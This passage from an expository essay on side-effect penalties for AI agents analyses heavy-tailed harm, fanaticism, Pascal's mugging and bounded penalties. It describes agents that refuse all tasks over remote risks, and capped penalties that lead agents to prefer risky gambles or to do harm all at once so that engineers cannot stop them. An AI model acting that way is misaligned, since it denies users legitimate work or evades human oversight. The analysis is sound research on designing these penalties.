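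A penalized agent therefore tends to choose actions whose reach it has underestimated. Suppose every available action would really affect 1,000 people, and the agent's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest estimate is typically about 150 people if the agent has three actions to choose from, and about 15 if it has twenty. The agent's choice looks safer as it considers more actions, even though all of them are equally harmful.

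Heavy tails make this worse for an agent that learns from experience. Suppose ten components are equally dangerous to restart, with the same exponent of 1.1 as before, and the agent has restarted each one 500 times. About two will have caused a large accident. The agent will avoid those two and prefer the other eight, which have only been luckier.

Smith and Winkler correct each estimate using a Bayesian model that includes what is known about similar options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that its author co-wrote a paper using the same kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's. Suppose actions of a certain kind typically affect 1,000 people, give or take a factor of ten, and the agent's estimates have errors of the same size. If the agent estimates that one of these actions affects 10 people, it should move the estimate halfway to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale,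 which makes it 100. The correction depends on accurate assumptions about similar actions. If those assumptions rule out very large accidents, the adjusted estimate will miss them too.

### Robust estimates of a mean

Some methods of estimating a mean are less sensitive to extreme observations than an ordinary average. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys the main ones. These methods can be nearly as reliable for heavy-tailed data as an ordinary average is for normally distributed data.

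One method, truncation, limits the influence of values above a threshold. The threshold has to rise as data accumulate for the estimate to approach the true mean. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) analyses a version that requires a known upper bound on the mean of Nᵇ for some power b greater than 1. No such bound exists if the tail exponent is 1 or less. If the exponent is 1.1, a bound exists only for b below 1.1, so the agent would need to know fairly precisely how heavy the tail is before using the method.

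Another method is the median of means, which *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) describes as dividing the data into groups, averaging each group, and taking the median of those averages. A single extreme case can then distort only one group's average. According to that paper, the method has an advantage over truncation because it requires no prior knowledge of the distribution. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, however, counts it among the methods that data alone can't fully determine. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) cites a version that works even when the variance is infinite, though every version requires the mean to exist.

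Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 restarts. In 999 of them ten people lost service, and in the other a million did.

| Method | Estimated number affected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1,010 |
| Truncation, counting larger cases as 1,000 | 11 |
| Median of means, ten groups of 100 | 10 |

The agent can't tell from the records alone whether the figure of a million was a logging error. If it was, the robust estimates are right and the ordinary average is about a hundred times too high. If one restart in a thousand really cuts off a million people, the average is right and the robust estimates are about a hundred times too low. The agent needs other evidence, such as whether a million people use the service.

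More data would eventually reveal a real risk. After 100,000 restarts, each of the ten groups would contain 10,000 restarts and about ten of the million-person failures, so the median of means would also be close to 1,010. A good robust estimator limits the influence of a few observations but still estimates the true mean, which is large here because of the rare failures. Keeping the truncation threshold at 1,000 permanently would hold the estimate at 11, but that would be a decision not to count people beyond the first thousand in each restart, rather than a way to estimate the mean.

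The same is true if the agent learns about the risk without any data. If it can see from the code that one restart in a thousand will cut off a million people, there is no sampling error for a robust method to correct.

Ahmad and Dobson solve this for power cuts by averaging the logarithms of the losses. In an earlier letter, *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), they show that this average is finite for any tail exponent above zero and that a few years of data can be enough to estimate it. It works well for tracking whether a grid is improving. In a penalty, however, it would treat an increase from ten victims to a hundred as being as bad as one from a million to ten million, which few designers would accept.

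A designer can lower the true mean by limiting how many people an action can reach. If the company divides its users among separate copies of the login service, with at most 10,000 people on each, restarting one copy can't affect more than 10,000 people. With an exponent of 0.7, the expected number affected is then about 50, compared with 3,100 when the limit is the population of the world. The designer knows this limit from how the system is built and doesn't have to guess it, but it holds only if a fault can't spread from one copy to another.

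## Fanaticism: when tiny chances of vast numbers decide

Dividing a service's users among separate copies limits the expected harm only if the agent is certain that a fault can't spread. Suppose a task is worth at most 100 points, the penalty is 1 point per person harmed, and the agent assigns a one in ten million chance to its action harming all 8 billion people. The expected total penalty is 800 points, so the agent refuses to act, even though the action would almost certainly harm nobody.

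Fanaticism is the view that a vast enough outcome outweighs any certain, modest one, however small the chance of the vast outcome. Most writing about it concerns vast goods, but *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states a version for losses, which applies to penalties. For any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite loss y so large that losing x for certain is better than losing y with probability p. An expected total penalty without a ceiling always has this property. For example, it treats a one in a billion chance of harming more than 10 billion people as worse than certainly harming ten.

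Averages are less prone to fanaticism. If nobody can lose more than 1 unit, the expected average and the ratio penalty can't exceed 1, however many people are at risk. But Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* points out that an average view also becomes fanatical if a single life can contain unlimited value. A penalty on average harm therefore still needs a limit on how much harm one person can suffer.

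### A bounded reward against an unbounded penalty

A penalty is more exposed to fanaticism than most goals, because designers have a good reason to limit the reward but not the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose this utility function for a powerful AI:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at a task such as filtering spam or making paperclips, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets the weight on impact. They bound u at a level the AI can come close to without much difficulty. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous number of paperclips. They don't bound R.

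In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, completing the task is worth at most a fixed amount, while the penalty R can exceed that amount by any factor. The limit on the task's value guards against reckless pursuit of the task, but it leaves nothing that could outweigh a remote chance of vast harm. If gains and losses were both unbounded, a tiny chance of saving billions of people might offset a tiny chance of harming them.

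How much this matters depends on what R measures. One candidate for R describes the world by billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any particular set of values. This R can't exceed 1, because two probabilities can't differ by more than that. But it gives a harmless change the same weight as a massacre if both shift the probabilities equally. A designer who wants R to reflect the number of people harmed will probably use the expected total, which has no upper limit.

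### Whose harm the penalty counts

If a task is worth 100 points and the penalty is 1 point per individual, the penalty cancels the task's whole value once the chance of harming everyone the penalty covers reaches 100 divided by their number. The table shows that chance for several populations. Two of the population figures are estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Russell cites his estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ biological humans, and Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites his estimate that an interstellar civilization could support at least 10⁵² digital lives. The number of mammals comes from *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, and the figure of 10³² future lives is an assumption.

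| Individuals covered | Number | Chance that cancels a 100-point task |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| Mammals alive at one time | 100 billion | 1 in a billion |
| Humans in the Virgo Supercluster | 10²³ | 10⁻²¹ |
| Assumed future lives | 10³² | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Digital lives | 10⁵² | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

With 10³² future lives at stake, a probability of 10⁻²⁹ produces a penalty of 1,000 points, ten times the value of the task.

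If the penalty counts only people now alive, it can't exceed 8 billion points, and a risk below one in 80 million can't block the task by itself. But the penalty then ignores a child born next year who drinks water that the agent polluted this year, and few designers would want that. Once the penalty covers future people, animals or digital minds, far smaller probabilities can decide what the agent does.

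An action might make future people worse off, or it might prevent them from existing, for example by causing human extinction. The total penalty as defined so far includes zero harm for anyone who doesn't exist, so extinction would add only the harm to people alive at the time. In the extinction case, the 10³² lives add to the penalty only if the designer also counts a prevented life as a harm.

Refusing an action because of a one in ten million risk isn't always fanatical. Some philosophers argue that a person can ignore long shots because one life is too short for any of them to be likely to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many agents' separate decisions. If copies of an AI agent took ten million independent actions, each with a one in ten million chance of harming everyone alive, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, so refusing is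 sensible if the estimate is right. This defense of refusing fails when the probability is 10⁻²⁹, because agents taking a billion such actions every second for a billion years would have only about a one in 3,000 chance of ever causing the harm.

Lowering the penalty per individual doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the designer wants the penalty for a 10⁻²⁹ chance of destroying 10⁵² digital lives to be at most 100 points. The penalty per life must then be at most 10⁻²¹ points. At that rate, the penalty for an action certain to harm all 8 billion people now alive would be less than a hundred-billionth of a point.

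### Refusing every action or ranking none

If the baseline is the agent doing nothing, inaction has no penalty by definition. Every action carries some remote chance of vast harm, and with 10³² lives at stake, a chance of 10⁻³⁰ is enough to make the agent abandon its task. The agent could hardly rule out a chance that small even for sending an email, so it would never do anything.

Chaotic effects make this worse. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. It serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They think this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. But a penalty that adds up losses case by case would count it. An action with a one in a million chance of leading to a war that harms 8 billion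 people, and the same chance of averting one, leaves the expected harm unchanged, but a penalty that ignores benefits still assigns it 8,000 points. Tarsney raises the possibility that every choice is like this, with sizable and nearly equal chances of causing a catastrophe and preventing one. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, so that unpredictable effects cancel.

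Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a probability above zero, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Inaction also has a penalty relative to this baseline. An AI that is running but idle may ignore a fault that its owners expected it to repair, and this could, with a tiny probability, lead to disaster.

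The agent then no longer refuses everything, but it has to choose by comparing remote risks. Suppose 10³² lives are at stake, and the chance of disaster is 2 × 10⁻²⁹ if the agent repairs the fault and 3 × 10⁻²⁹ if it doesn't. The difference in penalty is 1,000 points, ten times the value of the task. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely. If the possible harm has no upper limit, both penalties may be infinite, and then the agent can't rank the two options.

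### A chain of small steps

Every way of rejecting fanaticism has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

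Beckstead and Thomas note that a similar argument works for bad outcomes. Applied to a penalty, it compares prospects like these:

| Step | People harmed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.998 |
| n | 10ⁿ⁺¹ | 0.999ⁿ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰¹ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each prospect seems worse than the one before, because it would harm ten times as many people and is almost as likely to happen. But if every step makes things worse, the last prospect is worse than the first. The agent should then harm ten people for certain to avoid a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of harming a vast number. There are three ways to respond:

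- *Recklessness* accepts this conclusion. It is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- *Timidity* denies that every step makes things worse. At some point, no increase in the number of victims, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability.
- *Non-transitivity* denies that A must be worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C.

The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Without timidity, a large enough increase in harm always outweighs a slight drop in its probability, and a finite number of slight drops can reduce the probability from certainty to any value above zero.

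A penalty that gives each action a fixed number always ranks actions transitively, so its designer has to choose between recklessness and timidity. For an agent that minimizes an expected penalty, recklessness about harm means the penalty has no upper limit, and timidity means it has one. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against timidity about harm, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

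However, the chain needs vast numbers. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, it ends after about nine tenfold steps, with the probability still above 99%.

Mixing penalties doesn't avoid the choice either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who is unsure which theory of value is right, and uses expected utility to handle that uncertainty, must be reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory. A penalty weighted 99% on the average and 1% on the total has the same problem. With 10³² lives at stake, the probability of harm that cancels the value of a 100-point task rises only from 10⁻³⁰ under the total alone to about 10⁻²⁸.

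Wilkinson defends fanaticism with a similar chain, which he credits to Beckstead. It starts with saving one life for certain. The next option saves 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999, and the one after that saves 10 to the power 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999². About 69 million such steps bring the probability below 10⁻³⁰. The argument has only two premises, transitivity and a principle Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs. According to this principle, for some fraction r below 1, a large enough increase in a benefit always makes up for multiplying its probability by r.

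Wilkinson admits that some readers would rather give up Minimal Tradeoffs than accept fanaticism, and he sees no obvious problem with giving it up except that doing so is counterintuitive. He therefore adds a dilemma, which also applies to harm. Suppose a designer holds that harming 1,000 people for certain is at least as bad as a one in a trillion chance of harming any number of people. The designer must then compare that remote chance with harming one person for certain.

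If the remote chance of some vast harm is worse than harming one person for certain, then multiplying both harms by 1,000 changes the ranking, even though the choice has the same structure. If the remote chance isn't worse even than bruising one person for certain, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that a bruise at the higher one is at least as bad as any catastrophe at the lower one.

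Wilkinson finds both options more absurd than fanaticism. The first seems tolerable for a penalty, though. He rejects it because, in his view, a unit of moral value can't be worth less when there is more of it. But a penalty is a tool for controlling an agent, and its designer may have practical reasons to treat a risk to ten people differently from a risk to ten billion.

### Contradictions on both sides

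Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, argues that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect. Russell doubts these arguments because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism or with other principles that are hard to give up. One of the principles behind the arguments is separability, which holds that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better.

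Suppose an agent may harm people at two sites. Prospect W harms 2 people with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8 and so on. Prospects X and Y have the same probabilities but harm one person fewer each time, so each is better than W. By separability, X at one site and Y at the other must be better than W at both. But Russell, adapting an earlier proof, links the sites with an extra coin toss:

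| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Twice W's number, minus 1 |
| Y | Twice W's number, minus 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | Twice W's number | Twice W's number |

X and Y each still harm 1 person with a probability of 1/2, 3 with a probability of 1/4 and so on. Yet together they always harm the same number of people as W at both sites, so the combination can't be better. Limiting separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction, and the limited principle still supports fanaticism. But Russell isn't sure what reason could support the limited principle without also supporting the general one.

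W is a problem for an expected total penalty even at a single site. Its expected harm is infinite, so the agent would rather harm a trillion people for certain than choose W, even though W has a seven in eight chance of harming at most eight people. However many people W turns out to harm, the agent will consider that outcome less bad than the original prospect. Russell considers such prospects an especially unsettling consequence of fanaticism.

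Russell also shows that a limit on the value of good outcomes doesn't guarantee a limit on how bad outcomes can be. Suppose n happy lives have a value of −2⁻ⁿ, which rises with n but never reaches zero. An agent that maximizes expected value isn't fanatical about happy lives, and a fixed number of extra lives elsewhere never changes its ranking of options. Extending the formula to unhappy lives gives −2 for one, −4 for two and −1,024 for ten. These values have no lower limit, so the agent is fanatical about harm. Russell doesn't decide whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent view strange.

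Tarsney examines the opposite view, anti-fanaticism, which requires agents to give only limited weight to small probabilities. He argues that real choices are seldom between a certain outcome and a very unlikely one. Catastrophes have some probability whatever anyone does, and an action changes that probability slightly. A thorough anti-fanatic must therefore prefer a large enough certain benefit to avoiding a small enough increase in the probability of a disaster, however bad the disaster is and however likely it already is.

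This makes the agent's preferences circular, as a version of Tarsney's proof adapted to count people harmed shows. Suppose an agent thinks that sparing one person for certain is worth a one in a thousand shift towards any worse outcome. It faces a thousand equally likely cases and will harm 1,000 people in each. It can make a series of trades, each of which spares one person in every case but adds 1,001 victims in a single case, a different one each time. The agent would accept every trade, and after a thousand of them it would harm 1,001 people in every case, which is worse than where it started.

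| Trades made | Harm in cases with added victims | Harm in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 1,999 | 998 |
| 999 | 1,002 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | |

The agent accepts every trade, and after a thousand trades it harms 1,001 people for certain instead of 1,000. An agent that minimizes the expected total refuses the first trade, because that trade raises the expected harm by a thousandth of a unit.

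Tarsney's proof assumes very little beyond anti-fanaticism: that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that a guaranteed outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that any outcome could be at least slightly better or worse. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences instead, so that an agent needn't rank an unlikely vast harm against a guaranteed modest one. Such an agent can act like an anti-fanatic for a long time if it keeps track of its past choices and stops before they leave it worse off. A single numerical penalty can't leave two harms unranked, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The designer would need a second rule for unranked cases, such as asking a person.

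### Pascal's mugging

Other people can exploit a fanatical agent. In the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the agent refuses. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

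Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasons by something like Solomonoff induction, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates its predictions. A short program can calculate an enormous number, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that multiplies the probability by the harm would therefore pay the stranger, even though most people would dismiss the threat.

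An attacker can exploit an unbounded penalty without such exotic numbers. Suppose an agent ordering supplies online reads a threat to torture 10⁴⁰ digital minds if it completes the order. If the agent gives the threat a probability of 10⁻³⁰, completing the order incurs an expected penalty of 10 billion points, at one point per mind. The attacker can add a zero to the number of minds with one keystroke, and the expected penalty then grows unless the agent's probability falls at least tenfold.

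One reader of the post objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people only if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The cancellation would have to be almost perfect, because with 10⁴⁰ minds at stake, a difference of 10⁻³⁶ between the two probabilities is still worth 10,000 points. A third reader pointed out that anyone who takes such threats seriously can be controlled by whoever asserts a big enough number.

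This suggests that the penalty should ignore any harm that somebody else threatens to do, but that rule would not penalize an agent for giving a hospital's passwords to someone who had announced a plan to shut the hospital down.

### Making vast numbers less likely

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead, so that the chance that an agent can affect N people falls in proportion to 1/N. The reason is that if N people exist, only a few of them can decide what happens to all the others, so anyone who thinks they can is probably mistaken.

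If the probability is about 1/N and the harm is N units, the expected harm is about one unit, whatever number an attacker names. Only evidence can then change the penalty. A message that is a thousand times more likely to appear if the threat is real raises the penalty to about 1,000 units, whether the threat concerns a billion minds or 10⁴⁰.

Yudkowsky objected that this rule can stop an agent from learning. Suppose the stranger claims power over a googolplex of people, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and then tears open the sky to prove it. The agent must still believe the claim is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky estimated that a century of a person's sensory input could favor one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10 to the power 10²⁶, which is negligible compared with a googolplex. A physicist who followed the rule would also have to reject simple equations that fit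 all the data perfectly if they implied humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

The objection is much weaker for the numbers in the table of populations. Overcoming a prior probability of 10⁻³² takes about 106 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, and Yudkowsky estimates that a person's eyes deliver about a million bits of data a second. An agent that maintains a service with a hundred million users needs only about 27 bits to overcome the corresponding prior, and it can get them from the service's own records.

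Even in the extreme case, an agent that multiplies probability by harm responds to the torn sky. If the sight is a billion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, the expected harm rises to about a billion units. The agent then pays, even though it is still almost certain that the threat is empty. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, but less foolish than ignoring the sky. He would rather take such a sight as evidence that the original probability was wrong, though he admits that this isn't strictly coherent.

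The 1/N rule also does not make the expected total finite. If the chance of affecting more than n people falls as 1/n, the number affected follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1, which has an infinite mean. Yudkowsky combines Hanson's 1/N factor with Solomonoff's penalty for complexity. The number of people then cancels out of each term, and the remaining complexity factors have a finite sum.

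### Expectations that don't converge

The complexity penalty isn't enough on its own. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a theorem about agents that give a positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with their observations. The probabilities may take any form, as long as they have a positive, computable lower bound. For such an agent, a computable utility function has finite expected values if and only if the function is bounded.

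De Blanc lists all programs and takes the largest output that any of the first j programs produces. As j increases, this number exceeds every computable function infinitely often. He then uses these programs to build hypotheses under which the outcome is at least as extreme as that number. The probabilities of these hypotheses can't fall below the computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore each change the expected utility by at least 1, and the sum doesn't converge.

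*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly, and one of its corollaries applies to penalties. If a computable utility function has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy, including doing nothing, is either undefined or minus infinity. Armstrong and Levinstein's function has this problem whenever R is computable and the AI's observations can increase R without limit.

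The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. A penalty for actual harm to people doesn't satisfy this assumption, but a penalty that a program calculates from logs and sensor readings does.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including uncomputable utility functions, and suggests that bounding the utility may be the simplest. Another is to consider fewer hypotheses. A designer can do this by telling the agent that no action can affect more than 8 billion people, but then no evidence can convince the agent otherwise. Hanson's rule avoids the theorem by making the probabilities shrink as fast as the number of victims grows, which leaves them with no positive computable lower bound.

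Recent work on idealized agents has a similar restriction. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, from maximizing rewards to maximizing a wider class of utility functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. Because their agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is also bounded, so the proof doesn't cover a penalty that can grow without limit.

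## Bounded penalties and ignoring small probabilities

A designer can keep tiny chances of vast harm from dominating an agent's decisions by capping the penalty for harm or by having the agent ignore probabilities below some threshold. Both methods reduce this fanaticism, but they also lead the agent to accept risks that few designers would want it to take.

### Caps and flattening curves

Let H be the total harm in a case, at one unit per person, and let C be a ceiling of 1,000 units. The table compares four penalty functions on two actions with the same expected harm. One action harms 100 people for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of harming 10,000.

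| Penalty function | Formula | 100 people for certain | 1% chance of 10,000 | 8 billion for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | min(H, C) | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Saturating curve | C · H / (H + C) | 90.9 | 9.1 | just under 1,000 |
| Square root | √H | 10 | 1 | about 89,000 |
| Logarithm | log₁₀(1 + H) | 2.0 | 0.04 | 9.9 |

Only the hard cap and the saturating curve are bounded. The square root and the logarithm grow without limit, though more slowly than H.

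These figures apply the function f to the harm in each case and then take the expectation, E[f(H)]. Taking the expectation first, f(E[H]), doesn't prevent fanaticism. A 10⁻²⁹ chance of harming 10³² individuals has an expected total of 1,000 units, so capping the expected total at 1,000 leaves the penalty unchanged. Capping the harm in each case at 1,000 reduces the penalty to 10⁻²⁶.

A logarithmic penalty reduces fanaticism but doesn't eliminate it. A one in a billion chance of harm gets the same penalty as certain harm to one person only when the number of victims has about 300 million digits. No real population is that large, but someone making a threat can name a larger number. De Blanc's theorem about expectations that don't converge still applies, because the logarithm has no upper limit.

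### A preference for gambles

The square-root row shows the main drawback. Certain harm to 100 people gets a penalty of 10 points, while a 1% chance of harming 10,000 gets only 1, although the expected number of people harmed is 100 in both cases. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, and would do so until the chance of harming 10,000 people reached 10%, when the expected number of victims would be 1,000. With the logarithm, it would prefer the gamble up to a chance of about 50%.

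The gamble can be worse for everyone at risk. Suppose the certain harm would strike 100 people chosen at random from a group of 10,000, so each faces a 1% risk. A 9% chance of harming the whole group gives each person a 9% risk, but its square-root penalty is 9 instead of 10, so the agent chooses it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that bounded theories have the same defect, because if we add up everyone's welfare and then bound the total, we will sometimes prefer an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

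If the penalty is one per person harmed, capped at 1,000, then harming more than 1,000 people adds nothing to it. An agent that minimizes the expected penalty would therefore prefer a 9.9% chance of harming all 8 billion people, with an expected penalty of 99, to a 10% chance of harming 1,000 people, with an expected penalty of 100.

A defender might reply that harming 1,000 people is already so bad that lowering its probability matters a great deal. In an argument about saving lives, Beckstead and Thomas answer a similar defense by dividing the change into small steps. We can do the same with harm. For example, we can start with the 10% chance of harming 1,000 people, then raise the number of victims to 10,000 in 99% of the cases where harm occurs and spare one person in the other 1%. This looks clearly worse, yet the capped penalty falls from 100 to 99.999.

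The lower the ceiling on the penalty, the larger the risk of the worst outcome the agent will accept. If a task is worth 100 points and the ceiling is 1,000, the agent will accept almost a 10% chance of harming everyone alive. A ceiling of 100 million lowers that to one in a million. A ceiling of 8 billion matters only if the penalty covers more than the people now alive. With 10⁵² digital lives at stake, that ceiling raises the chance of harming them all that would cancel out a 100-point task from 10⁻⁵⁰ to one in 80 million. But the penalty for harming all those lives is then no larger than the penalty for harming everyone alive today. Kosonen also warns in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) that a very high ceiling can still produce verdicts that seem fanatical.

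### One action or a whole record

The designer must also decide whether the function applies to each action separately or to the agent's total harm over time. Suppose an agent has to restart 100 components, and each restart disturbs 100 different people. If each action receives a separate square-root penalty, restarting the components one at a time adds up to 100 × 10 = 1,000 points. Restarting them all in one action disturbs the same 10,000 people, but the penalty is only 100 points. A hard cap of 1,000 points per action gives the same tenfold reduction. The agent therefore has a reason to do its harm all at once, even when a gradual approach would let engineers notice a problem and stop the restarts.

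Applying the function to cumulative harm removes that incentive, because either route leads to the same total. The penalty for each action is then the amount by which it raises f(H). But an agent that has reached its cap can harm any number of people without further penalty. Under a square root, harming the first 100 people adds 10 points to the penalty, but harming another 100 after the first 10,000 adds only about half a point.

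An agent that is unsure how much harm it has already done behaves even more strangely. Kosonen gives an example about humanity's past, in which a bounded theory ranks a small benefit in the unlikely case that the past was mediocre above a large benefit in the likely case that it was great. A cumulative cap has a similar effect. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it has already passed its cap and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has harmed nobody. It would rather harm a million people if it has passed the cap than one person if it has harmed nobody, because only the second harm would add to its penalty.

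Restarting the count every day would limit the damage from a bad record, but it would also give the agent a reason to concentrate its harm on a single day.

### Events that nobody can change

The dependence on past harm is an instance of the more general objection that bounded and flattening functions violate Background Independence. Wilkinson defends this principle, under which adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options never changes their ranking.

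Suppose an agent must choose between harming 100 people for certain and taking a 2% chance of harming 10,000. Its square-root penalty applies to all the harm in the world, including harm the agent did not cause.

| Harm that happened anyway | Added penalty for the certain harm | Added penalty for the 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 people | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The agent takes the gamble if nobody else has suffered, but chooses the certain harm if 10,000 people suffered somewhere else, even thousands of years ago. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, after an older argument against average utilitarianism. An agent would need to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do now, even though its choices cannot affect ancient Egyptians.

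A side-effect penalty avoids this version of the objection because it measures harm relative to a baseline. The ancient Egyptians suffered just as much in the baseline, so their suffering adds nothing to H. This is a good answer for harm that the agent cannot influence at all.

Capping the penalty doesn't help with harm that every useful option causes. Suppose any way of restarting the login service disturbs 5,000 people, and one careless method disturbs another 50,000. If the baseline is doing nothing and the cap is 1,000, both methods have a penalty of 1,000, and the agent has no reason to be careful. If the baseline is the careful restart, the careless method has a penalty of 1,000 and the careful one has none, so nothing discourages the agent from restarting the service carefully when it doesn't need to.

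Counting only one's own effect creates another problem when many agents do it. Suppose a thousand agents each choose between harming 100 people for certain and a 9% chance of harming 10,000. If each agent applies a square-root penalty to its own effect, they all gamble, and together they harm about 900,000 people instead of 100,000. A single square-root penalty on their total harm would favor the certain option, because the total across a thousand gambles is almost predictable. Beckstead and Thomas mention objections by Greaves and colleagues to judging actions only by the difference they make, and note that these objections apply to every timid view.

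### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to leave the harm uncapped and ignore improbable cases. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 for a gambling puzzle. More recently, the philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may rationally ignore very small probabilities, and the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should.

Kosonen collects several proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignored. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion but thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person.

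The table applies these thresholds to an expected total penalty.

| Threshold | Expected victims ignored just below it, with 8 billion at risk | Expected victims counted just above it, with 10³² at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10²⁸ |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | about 55,000 | about 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.000004 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Buffon's threshold makes the agent ignore serious risks to people now alive. With Monton's threshold, the agent ignores almost nothing that matters to them, but a chance just above the threshold can still block any task if enough future lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold excludes every objectionable long shot without also excluding some acceptable ones.

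Wilkinson's objection about nearly equal probabilities applies to any exact threshold. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the agent prefers a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of harming everyone alive to a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of bruising one person. The agent's estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough for it to tell these probabilities apart.

Smith's case for ignoring small probabilities starts from this lack of precision. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so rules for them must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so we must also be allowed to ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin as well. If we may ignore probabilities below ε, tolerance lets us ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. (The reply targets a fixed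 threshold. Smith prefers one that can vary with the options, and that version is compatible with fanaticism.)

Other defenders of ignoring small probabilities don't set an exact threshold. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, argues that formal decision theory stops being useful below some vague level of probability, and that we may then disregard its results. In a comment on the post, Richard Chappell objects that any complete set of dispositions, formal or not, must still be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replies that it is reasonable not to commit to a choice before facing it. A designer can't easily use this reply, because writing a penalty into a program means committing in advance. The designer could have the agent consult a person about very unlikely disasters, but would then have to specify when the agent should ask.

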